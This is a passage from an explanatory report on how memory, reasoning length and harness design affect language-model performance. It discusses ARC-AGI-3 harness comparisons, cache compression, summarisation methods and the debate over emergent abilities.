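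A four-layer transformer predicted 95% of next rows without error, but 40% of rows two steps ahead and less than 25% of rows beyond that. Rodkin and colleagues then tried different ways to help it predict further ahead.

| Change | Furthest step at which it helped |
|---|---|
| Wider layers | Little gain at any step |
| More layers, up to 16 | 3 |
| Memory passed from one segment of the input to the next | 2 |
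| Repeated use of the same layers, as often as the model chooses | 2 |
| RL, with room to write intermediate tokens | 3 |
| Training on written-out intermediate rows | 4, the most tested |

Segment memory and written rows, two kinds of working memory, gave quite different results. Segment memory carries information forward within the model but allows only a limited number of further operations on it. Written rows go back in at the first layer, so the model can apply the rule again to each one. When the model was trained on those rows, its accuracy stayed above 90% at all four steps.

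The RL result also bears on the dispute about new abilities. The researchers started with a model that could predict one step and never showed it the intermediate rows. Further ordinary training on final answers didn't help, but RL let it predict three steps. As in Sun and colleagues' first stage, the reward gave partial credit, here for each correct cell. The model still used a rule it could already apply, so by the strict standard it may only have learned to solve longer problems of the same kind.

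Rodkin and colleagues also turned the task into a story about friends around a table who raise or lower their hands. With seven friends and a simple rule, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 72% right when predicting one round ahead and 69% when predicting four rounds ahead. With 20 friends and the harder rules, no model they tested got more than 10% right, even with a budget of up to 20,000 thinking tokens. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

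### When more thinking doesn't help

Longer thinking can also make answers worse. It gives a model more chances to correct a mistake, but also to abandon a correct answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues built tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. In one task, the model must count the pieces of fruit someone has, given an apple and an orange, but the question includes an irrelevant statement about probabilities. As Claude models reasoned for longer, they increasingly used the irrelevant numbers in their answers. OpenAI's models mostly ignored the numbers, but were more likely to apply a memorised solution when a simple question looked like a famous problem.

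Psychologists distinguish how much a person can keep in mind from how well the person can use it. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested both in open models with 7 to 72 billion weights. The models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, whereas people typically manage seven. But when the models had to repeat 15 digits backwards, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 83%. Fifteen digits is still far beyond most people, but the models had all the digits in their input and often failed to reorder them.

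In a card-sorting test, a player must work out from feedback whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and then notice when the rule changes. Healthy adults get about 77% right. Given the same instructions as people, the models got 12–41%, and with explicit advice on strategy the best reached 52%. Reasoning models did little better, and their chains of thought often hadn't ended after 30,000 tokens.

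Reasoning helped much more in a test of attention, where the model must respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore the letters around it. When the outer letters called for a different response, reasoning raised one small model's accuracy from 47% to 91%, but used hundreds of tokens on a task that takes a person half a second. So extra thinking can make up for a model's poor control over what is in its context window, but not reliably. De Langis and colleagues tested only fairly small models, and leading ones may do better.

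*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, makes the best-known claim that reasoning models break down. It tested models on puzzles whose size could be increased step by step, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. On easy puzzles, models without long reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, and all the models failed completely on hard ones. Near the point of failure, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had tokens left.

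Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of these failures occurred because the models lacked room to write out the answer. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, models could write it. He also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

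The output limit can't explain every failure, however. At about ten tokens per move, Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens has room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk tower but not the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. The models were already failing with ten disks, where writing out the solution once takes only about 10,000 tokens. They may have used up tokens by writing the moves several times, or made a mistake somewhere in the 1,023 moves. Even at 99.9% accuracy per move, only 36% of such lists would have no errors. The Apple results therefore reflect both limited room for output and unreliable execution, and neither shows that the models lacked the method.

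### Spending a fixed amount of memory

Someone with a limited amount of memory has to divide it between the weights and the room to think. Kim and colleagues studied this choice in 1,700 settings, using six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. They write the total memory as

M = M_weights(N, P) + M_kv(N, π, T, G),

where N is the number of weights and P the number of bits for each. T is the number of tokens in an answer, G the number of answers written in parallel, and π the method, if any, for compressing the cache. The first term is roughly N times P. Without compression, the second grows in proportion to both T and G.

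The tests were AIME25, the 2025 edition of the mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, which requires more knowledge of science. For small models, more weights were a better use of memory than more thinking. In both comparisons below, the two settings need almost the same memory, and the larger model with the shorter answer did better on AIME25.

| Model | Length of answer | Weights | Cache | Total | Result |
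|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, 8 bits | 18,000 tokens | 0.71 GB | 1.92 GB | 2.63 GB | Worse |
| 1.7B, 8 bits | 6,000 tokens | 1.93 GB | 0.64 GB | 2.57 GB | Better |
| 1.7B, 8 bits | 18,000 tokens | 1.93 GB | 1.92 GB | 3.85 GB | Worse |
| 4B, 4 bits | 10,000 tokens | 2.49 GB | 1.37 GB | 3.86 GB | Better |

Once the weights took up about 4.2 GB, the size of the 4-billion-weight model at 8 bits per weight, longer answers became the better use of memory until they stopped improving the score. With more than 10 GB in total, the best settings consistently allowed over 20,000 tokens. This is partly because doubling the length of an answer increases a large model's total memory use by a smaller proportion. A 30,000-token answer from the smallest model needs a cache four and a half times as large as its 8-bit weights, while for the largest model the cache is less than a quarter of the size of the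 weights.

Voting among several answers followed the same pattern. For models with less than 4.2 GB of weights, it used memory less effectively than generating one longer answer or using a larger model. For models above that size, voting improved the results, and the best number of answers grew with the memory available. Sixteen answers of 30,000 tokens each from the largest model take 117 GB of memory, almost twice as much as its 16-bit weights.

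The best precision depended on the task. On the mathematics test, 8 or 16 bits per weight usually gave the best result for the memory used. The 8-billion-weight model at 8 bits beat the 14-billion one at 4 bits, although their weights take almost the same space. On the science test, 4 bits was generally best. Kim and colleagues suggest that calculation suffers when the weights are less exact, while knowledge benefits from as many weights as possible. The point about knowledge fits Roberts and colleagues' finding that factual questions favour larger models.

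These results assume that one user needs the whole model. When 16 answers share one copy of the weights, each accounts for only a sixteenth of the memory the weights take up, and the smallest model is never the best choice. The model with 14 billion weights wrote faster at 4 bits (10,000 tokens in 130 seconds) than at 16 bits (6,000 tokens in 138 seconds), but 4 bits never gave the best accuracy for a given speed at any model size. The threshold of 4.2 GB comes from one family of models and two tests, and Kim and colleagues expect it to change as models improve. It should still hold more generally that a small model's ability can limit it before memory does, so giving it more memory for thinking may be the wrong remedy.

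### Compressing the cache to think for longer

A smaller cache leaves room for more thinking. One way to shrink it is to store the keys and values with fewer bits per number. Another is eviction, which deletes the entries of tokens that seem unimportant. Kim and colleagues found that both methods improved accuracy for the same memory at every weight precision. A model with 4 billion 16-bit weights reached nearly the same top score with a cache of 8,000 tokens as with a full one. Eviction worked better than lower cache precision for small models, and the two were about equally good for large ones. Kim and colleagues put the boundary between small and large at 4.2 GB of weights in one place and at 8.9 GB in another. Storing the cache at 2 bits per number reduced accuracy even in the large models.

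Simple eviction rules, such as deleting the token that currently gets the least attention, can remove information the model will need later. Łańcucki and colleagues instead train the model to select what to delete. For each new token, a small learned formula in each attention head determines whether to mark the token's cache entry for deletion. A marked entry stays for another 256 tokens, so the model can copy useful information from it into later entries. When the researchers deleted marked entries immediately, performance dropped rapidly. In about 1,000 steps of extra training, the model learns to reproduce the original model's predictions with a cache one eighth as large.

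They then compared the compressed and original models at equal memory use and similar running time, so the compressed ones could write longer chains or more of them. The compressed version of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored on average 9.1 points higher on AIME 2024, 7.6 on GPQA Diamond and 9.6 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. A programming problem counted as solved if any attempt passed, so that gain may be smaller for someone who has to pick one attempt.

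PENCIL, the system that deletes finished work, needed training examples with markers that showed what to delete. Here the model learns which individual cache entries it can do without. Both methods can raise the model's score without teaching it new mathematics, because memory partly limited the score. A forecast based on the size of a model's cache would miss this gain.

### The supply of memory

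Compressing caches matters commercially because the fast memory next to an AI chip is expensive and limited. On a chip with 80 GB, Qwen3-32B at 8 bits per weight leaves about 47 GB for caches, enough for six answers of 30,000 tokens at the same time. If eightfold compression worked equally well on this model, the same chip could handle about fifty.

Demand from data centres has also raised the price of ordinary memory, since the same manufacturers make both kinds. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Samsung had increased the prices of some server memory by up to 60% since September. The next month Micron, another large manufacturer, announced it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply bigger customers.

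A 60% rise in memory prices is small compared with Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, and memory is only part of that cost. A shortage can still slow the use of long reasoning if companies can't buy enough memory at any price. It would first affect the longest reasoning chains and the largest numbers of parallel attempts, because their caches take the most space. The highest benchmark scores often depend on long chains or many attempts, so a model might achieve a score in testing long before its developer could offer the same performance to many users.

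## What happens when the same model is allowed to keep its earlier reasoning?

When a new model reasons better over long tasks, its weights, training and memory have usually all changed. Tests on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, come closer to a controlled experiment. OpenAI and ARC Prize each ran a single model on the same games several times, changing mainly what the software kept between moves.

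### The games and the score

Each game is played on a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, which language models receive as text. Each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes a move or selects a cell, then sees the new grid. Nothing moves between turns. The first level is easy and introduces the basic rule. Later levels combine that rule with new ones, so a player who has forgotten level 2 will struggle in level 5.

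*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, defines the score for a completed level as

S = min(1.15, h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number taken by a good human player seeing the game for the first time. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A game's score is an average over its levels in which level 6 counts six times as much as level 1, and the benchmark score is the average over all games. Suppose a game has six levels. A model that completes all of them with twice the human number of actions scores 25%. A model that plays the first three levels as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores 29%. Similar scores can therefore describe very different players.

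There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games that ARC Prize uses for official scores, and 55 private games for a competition. Scores from different sets aren't interchangeable, and ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. The April 2026 version of the paper describes the public games as easier for both people and AI, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones.

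### Five rules for what to keep

Before each move, a reasoning model writes reasoning that the user doesn't see, and then a reply that contains the move. A harness can treat these in several ways.

| Rule | What the model can use at the next move | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Discard reasoning after every action | Past boards, moves and visible replies | The private reasoning behind each move |
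| Drop the oldest context | The most recent part of the history | Everything older |
| Keep visible notes | Whatever it wrote in its replies | Whatever it didn't write down |
| Retain reasoning | Its earlier private reasoning too | Nothing, until the window fills up |
| Compaction | A summary of older context, plus recent context | Details missing from the summary |

The official harness combined the first three rules. It told the model, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn", so the model could leave itself notes, but the harness deleted its private reasoning. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Each board takes 4,096 characters, one per cell, so at most about 42 boards fit. In one complete run on the public games listed in Agno's *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, a leaderboard from a company that makes agent software, the model took 7,189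 actions for 183 levels, or about 39 per level. With the official harness, a model would therefore often be unable to see one level's boards by the end of the next.

A system that drops old context can still play well. The Duck, from Tufa Labs, won ARC Prize's first open-source milestone prize for these games while keeping only its instructions and recent history in context. But it plays by writing Python in a live session, where variables can preserve information after the text has left its context window.

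### The same model before and after

GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored only 0.43% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from that model and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. OpenAI then ran a similar analysis of GPT-5.6 Sol and traced much of the model's confusion to the harness. Sol's private reasoning disappeared after each action, so it had to work out the game again at every move, with access to its past actions but not the plan behind them.

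In July 2026 OpenAI replaced the harness with one that retained Sol's reasoning and used compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. Sol spent less time thinking before each move and followed more coherent strategies over a whole game. Here, better memory reduced inference compute because Sol no longer had to reconstruct its earlier reasoning.

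Sol's official score of 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, so it isn't comparable to the 38.3%. Comparing them would make a threefold gain look almost fivefold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has a similar problem. Claude Opus 5's 30.2% is also an official score on the semi-private games, so Sol's result with the new settings doesn't show which model is better.

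The experiment also has limits as a test of memory. OpenAI ran it on its own model and published no scores for each setting alone, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from retained reasoning and how much from compaction. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier private reasoning, so removing that reasoning both takes away information and puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for. A model trained to play from visible notes alone might lose much less.

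ARC Prize's September 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra are more informative because ARC Prize itself ran both the Standard harness, which keeps only visible notes, and the Provider Adapter, which retains reasoning and uses compaction. It ran both on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
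| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The usual comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, takes the best result from each harness, at different levels of effort. At the same level, the difference ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 points at low effort. With the Standard harness, more reasoning before each move seems to make up for part of the lost memory. With the Provider Adapter, effort barely changes the score, but the scores are so close to 100% that there is little room for a difference. ARC Prize runs each evaluation only once, so a gap of a point or two means little.

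More effort also made runs cheaper with the Provider Adapter, and in most cases with the Standard harness too. This is probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer actions, while one that doesn't keeps taking actions, which add to the cost, until ARC Prize stops it at five times the human number. Across both task sets and all effort levels, ARC Prize found that runs with the Provider Adapter were about 3.66 times faster than those with the Standard harness. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

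Retained reasoning is hard to credit for the top row of the table, where Astra's score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. If Astra wrote no private reasoning at this setting, there was none to retain, so the gain must have come from compaction or the fuller conversation history that comes with it. The Standard harness keeps visible replies but deletes private reasoning, which might explain why low effort did worse than no reasoning with that harness. With reasoning off, a model has to do any working in its visible reply, but at low effort some of that working may move into private reasoning and be deleted. ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation, but it fits the Provider Adapter results, where low effort did slightly better than no reasoning.

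Astra's visible notes were already unusually good. It invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a plan to move two coloured mechanisms. The Standard harness lets a model write down everything it needs, but the score depends on how well the model predicts what will matter later, a skill people also need when they take notes.

### When the harness adds more than memory

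Some companies report much larger gains from their own harnesses. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares Claude Opus 5's score using the company's open-source software with the model's official 30.16%. The two scores almost certainly come from different games. The article doesn't name its task set but mentions 25 games, the number in the public set, and *Schema* (2026), a paper on another system for playing those games, confirms that ARC Prize doesn't release the other two sets for general academic use. ARC Prize hasn't verified the 99.95% score on the semi-private set.

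Even if the score holds up, memory is only part of what changed. The Strands software writes every board and move to a log file. Whenever the model runs out of planned moves, the software starts a fresh agent, which can search the log, write and run Python scripts, and save its next moves to another file. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games. Those scripts can simulate a game or search for a path, so the model gained tools for calculation and planning as well as external memory. The published code builds on PRO-LONG, a research harness for ARC-AGI-3, which weakens the article's claim that this is the same minimal harness developers use in ordinary products.

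When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the model also built its own tools. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for patrols. It checked the programs' predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no scratch pad or code.

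High scores on the public games are also easier to get, because anyone can study those games. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. Agno lists four runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games that scored between 94.8% and 100%, far above the 38.3% OpenAI got with retained reasoning and compaction. Three of those runs are labelled "warm", which probably means they began with knowledge saved from earlier play.

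### Whose ability is it?

OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with settings that readers rarely notice, and that the official harness understated what Sol could do. OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so it thinks tests should use them too. On this view, Sol already had the ability when OpenAI released it, rather than gaining it in July 2026. A forecaster who accepts this should also doubt earlier low scores from the same harness, since other models may have been more capable than those scores suggested.

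According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that any customer can use, but rejects harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He concedes that comparisons become less equal when each company uses its own settings, but considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses. It keeps the Standard one because it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

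Custom harnesses call for caution because one that helps on one unseen game may not help on another. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games and then tested those harnesses on all 25. With one of them, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three that the researchers had worked with. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as proof that such gains don't carry over to unseen games, but the example shows that they carry over to some and not to others.

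Another reading is that the score should be credited to the software. TNW argues that an assembled system scored 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. On this view, the ability first appeared when someone put the system together, and a forecaster who tracks only models would miss it. The argument is stronger for the Strands result than for Astra's, because the Provider Adapter contains no strategy for the games and uses documented features that any developer can switch on. The model also matters a lot, since Sol reached only 38.3% with the same two features. Sol's score was on the public games, but the difference in task sets is unlikely to explain a gap of about 60 points.

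I would put most weight on Chollet's distinction, because it depends on where the knowledge came from. A summary of Astra's own history contains only what Astra worked out, while a harness tuned on the games may contain what its programmers worked out. The line between model and harness will still move over time. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from outside harnesses will end up inside companies' products. Chain of thought, for example, began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and became part of OpenAI's o1. "The model alone" may then include software that used to count as a harness.

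None of this settles whether the ability is new by the strict standard. For at least one game it isn't, because Sol had already completed a whole game with the official harness. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that Sol was the first verified frontier model to do so. To find out for the games where it failed, someone would have to run it on each one many times under the old rules. Sol's official evaluation cost close to $20,000, so a hundred repetitions would cost about two million dollars.

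### Training a model to use its own summaries

The ARC-AGI-3 experiments changed the memory of models that had already been trained. Other researchers train models to work with a smaller memory, and their experiments show that summaries can lose information but that models benefit from learning to use them.

LightThinker, an earlier system from Zhejiang University and Ant Group, replaces each finished thought with a few special tokens and deletes the text. In one school mathematics problem, the model had found the right answer, but the compressed version kept only two of the three numbers (8,000, 4,000 and 24,000) it needed for its final solution, so that solution was wrong. Across four tests, this compression lowered a Llama model's average accuracy from 71.3% to 66.9%.

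*LightThinker++* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a model recover the detail it loses by summarising its reasoning. The model manages its context with three commands. "Commit" replaces a finished step with a summary and stores the full text elsewhere, "expand" brings the full text back, and "fold" returns to the summary. The stored text is external memory, so the theorem that repeated summarising limits a system to constant memory doesn't apply in the same way.

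To teach these commands, Zhu and colleagues had a stronger model solve problems under the same restriction, with software hiding the full text of each step once the model committed it. They kept only solutions that reached the right answer and used the commands sensibly, for example by folding only steps the model had expanded. They then compared the trained model with one trained on full-length solutions from the same process.

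The results come from two separate settings, which the paper's abstract does not distinguish. When Zhu and colleagues set the system up for speed, the peak number of tokens in context fell by 69.9% and accuracy stayed the same. When they set it up for quality, the peak fell by 45.0% and average accuracy rose by 2.42%. The benefit was clearer in long web research tasks. An ordinary agent's context grew to 100,000 tokens within 60 rounds, while the trained agent's stayed at 30,000–40,000 even after 80 rounds. The trained agent's success rate on a single attempt was also 4.4% higher on average.

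Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, go further and delete the whole chain of thought at regular intervals. The model reasons about a problem for up to 16,000 tokens and then writes a summary of one or two paragraphs. The software discards the reasoning and starts the model again with only the problem and the summary. After each new round, the model updates the summary. Twelve rounds give it a budget of 192,000 tokens, but its context never holds much more than 20,000. For a model the size of Qwen3-4B, this keeps the cache to about 3 GB instead of more than 25 GB.

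They also trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model to work this way. In reinforcement learning, the model received a problem and a summary of an earlier attempt, and got a reward if its next attempt reached the right answer. The software stored the summaries so that the model could later practise on late rounds without regenerating the earlier ones. The table shows scores on the November 2025 edition of HMMT, a mathematics competition held after the base model's release.

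| Model | What it works from | Token budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The problem only | 16,000 | 39.8% |
| Base model | Its full previous attempt | 192,000 | 50.0% |
| Base model | A summary | 192,000 | 56.7% |
| After ordinary RL | The problem only | 32,000 | 48.3% |
| After ordinary RL | A summary | 192,000 | 60.2% |
| After RL with summaries | A summary | 192,000 | 66.3% |

With summaries, the unchanged base model gained 17 points, though it also used up to twelve times as many tokens. Comparing summaries with full previous attempts is fairer because the budgets are equal, and summaries scored 6.7 points higher despite containing less. Wu and colleagues attribute this to summaries keeping the context within the lengths the model was trained on and removing passages that would distract it. Summaries of two paragraphs or more did best, and very short ones did worse.

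Training added almost another 10 points, and with a budget of 512,000 tokens the trained model came close to 70%. So a model can learn to make better use of the same amount of memory. But the method doesn't always beat one long chain of thought. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a specialised reasoning model of the same size, scored lower on HMMT (62.5%) but higher on AIME 2025 (81.3% against 74.9%). Wu and colleagues consider it more likely that AIME problems were in the models' training data. The specialised model gained less from summaries than the base model had, partly because it sometimes didn't use them.

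Wu and colleagues then tested whether the method only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. They chose hard problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 separate attempts. With summaries and a budget of 256,000 tokens, the base model solved 20% of them at least once in 16 attempts, and the trained model solved nearly 35%. Each attempt had 16 rounds, for a total of 256, so the base model had about as much room to reason as in its 256 failed attempts. Only the last round of each attempt counted.

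This is close to the repeated test that the ARC-AGI-3 results lack, and it suggests that building on earlier work can solve problems that starting over many times does not. But selecting problems that went unsolved in 256 separate attempts makes the new method look better than it is. A problem that the model solves in 0.3% of attempts has a 46% chance of remaining unsolved after 256 attempts, so another 256 would probably have solved some of these problems. A second batch of separate attempts on the same problems would show how much of the 20% was luck.

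## Why can a gradual gain look like a sudden new ability?

A model that fails a problem 256 times and then solves it with a different kind of memory seems to have suddenly gained an ability. Researchers have debated similar jumps between smaller and larger models since 2022. Some of these jumps come from how tests score answers, and others from real changes in what a model can do.

### The debate about emergent abilities

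*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. In a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 2 × 10²² operations of training compute and 13 billion weights, and then did much better. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ operations and 68 billion weights for the same jump, so the task alone didn't determine the threshold.

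Early failures can also mislead forecasters. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its design or training goal might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later did better than chance without the changes they had proposed.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that most such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose that a model's prediction error per token falls smoothly with its number of weights N, as (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The model then gives the right token a probability of

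p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

and gets an answer of L tokens entirely right with a probability of about p^L. As the model grows, p rises gradually, but p^L stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. The table shows this for answers of five digits, with one token per digit.

| Accuracy per digit | Average number of wrong digits | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
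| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% |

To test whether the scoring method can make a gradual gain look sudden, Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same GPT-3 answers to arithmetic problems in two ways. The share of exactly correct answers jumped with model size, but the number of tokens that needed correcting fell smoothly. When they added more test questions, they found that even the smallest models beat chance. A smaller test can miss such low accuracy. For example, a model that gets 30% of digits right would get only 0.24% of five-digit answers right, so it would have a 78% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

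On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the model's answer to match the reference answer exactly. The other, used for multiple-choice questions, gives full marks if the model ranks the right option first, however narrowly, and none otherwise.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains. They thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which don't need a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the jumps they examined in LaMDA's multiple-choice results disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options.

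The jump can matter in practice even if the underlying progress is smooth, because many real tasks are all-or-nothing. An invoice total with four of its five digits right is still wrong. Forecasters can use partial credit to measure progress before the jump, but smooth gains in partial credit are no reason to expect useful performance to improve smoothly too.

### Thresholds that better scoring doesn't remove

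*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares models by training loss instead of size. Loss is the average of −ln p over the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The researchers trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same collection of text.

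On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exams and the English and Chinese versions of a school mathematics test, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, whatever the size of the model. At that loss, the model gives the right next token a geometric average probability of about 11%. As the loss fell further, scores rose gradually rather than jumping.

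The bend in the exam results remained when Du, Zeng and colleagues used continuous scores. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but it was no better than 0.75 until the loss fell to 2.2. A model would score 0.75 by giving each of four options a 25% probability. A score can therefore improve smoothly before a model does any better than guessing. This check covered only the exams, so compounding errors could still explain part of the bend in the mathematics results. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text, because losses on different texts aren't comparable.

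Jumps can also come from chance. Training starts from random weights, and researchers usually train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random starting points. They trained the models on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The groups remained separate when the researchers measured the loss on each answer's worst token instead of counting exact matches.

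Suppose successful models score 90%, failed ones score 5%, and increasing model size raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%. The average score rises from 39% to 56%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. Someone who trains one model of each size could see a jump, no change or a fall.

Zhao and colleagues found a minimum size. Successful models first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, but most models succeeded only at considerably larger sizes. An ability can therefore become possible at a size well below the one at which a single training run is likely to show it.

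They found the same two groups in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, when they reset some of its final layers 80 times and retrained it each time on news mixed with exam questions. With 10% exam questions, one group scored near zero because it didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. A model three times as large reliably learned the format from the same mix. The jump was mainly in answering multiple-choice questions in the required format. The resets also only imitate separate training runs.

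Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the change inside the model. They examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a set of language models with copies saved throughout training. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smallest models never learned this, while all those with 160 or 410 million weights did, at different points in training. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved copies.

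They then took the copy from just before the rise and replaced the attention patterns of 16 heads with those from the copy just after it. This recovered most of the ability, so the earlier copy had failed mainly because its attention was on the wrong parts of the text. In separate experiments with artificial tasks, a longer context made learning more abrupt and could determine whether a model solved a task completely or made no progress. These experiments used small models and simple tasks, but they suggest that some jumps are real changes in the model, even though its average prediction error falls smoothly.

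### When small errors compound

The arithmetic of long answers also applies to tasks with many steps. If any error ruins the task, a model with accuracy p per step completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The length that it completes half the time is therefore

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Length completed half the time | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 0.003% |
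| 99% | 69 steps | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 99% |

When errors are rare and independent, the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without a mistake is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but multiplies the number of steps by ten. This is one way that the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, could keep doubling while gains on short tests shrink.

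Under the strict standard, the model in the first row can do the 100-step task, but it would succeed only about once in 38,000 attempts. Hundreds of failures in a row therefore wouldn't distinguish it from a model that can't do the task at all.

### Testing execution by itself

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how long models can carry out a plan they are given. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

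The study tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights and Google's Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Larger models lasted for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per step, that would have taken 69 turns.

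The formula fails here because accuracy fell as the task continued. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of the model's earlier answers with one in which they controlled the share of errors. They checked whether the model made the next update correctly, even if the total it started from was wrong. With an error-free record, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, which shows that length itself did some harm. Accuracy was lower still when the record contained more errors.

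Errors in a model's earlier answers make it more likely to err again, an effect called self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation. Greater size reduced the harm from length but not from earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record of earlier answers was correct, but they still did worse when it contained errors.

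Letting Qwen3 models think before each answer removed the effect of earlier mistakes. At turn 100, they were about as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their training may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. It may also have helped that the software deleted their earlier reasoning and that they rarely referred back to earlier answers.

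Gemma3-12B also lasted longer when it could see only its most recent turns, and a shorter record worked better. This is possible because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns. Asking models to check their earlier work was less successful, because the checks used up the context window and sometimes contained errors.

Sinha and colleagues also tested models with thinking by giving them many words in a single turn and looking for the longest list they could add correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column shows the accuracy per step that the formula would require.

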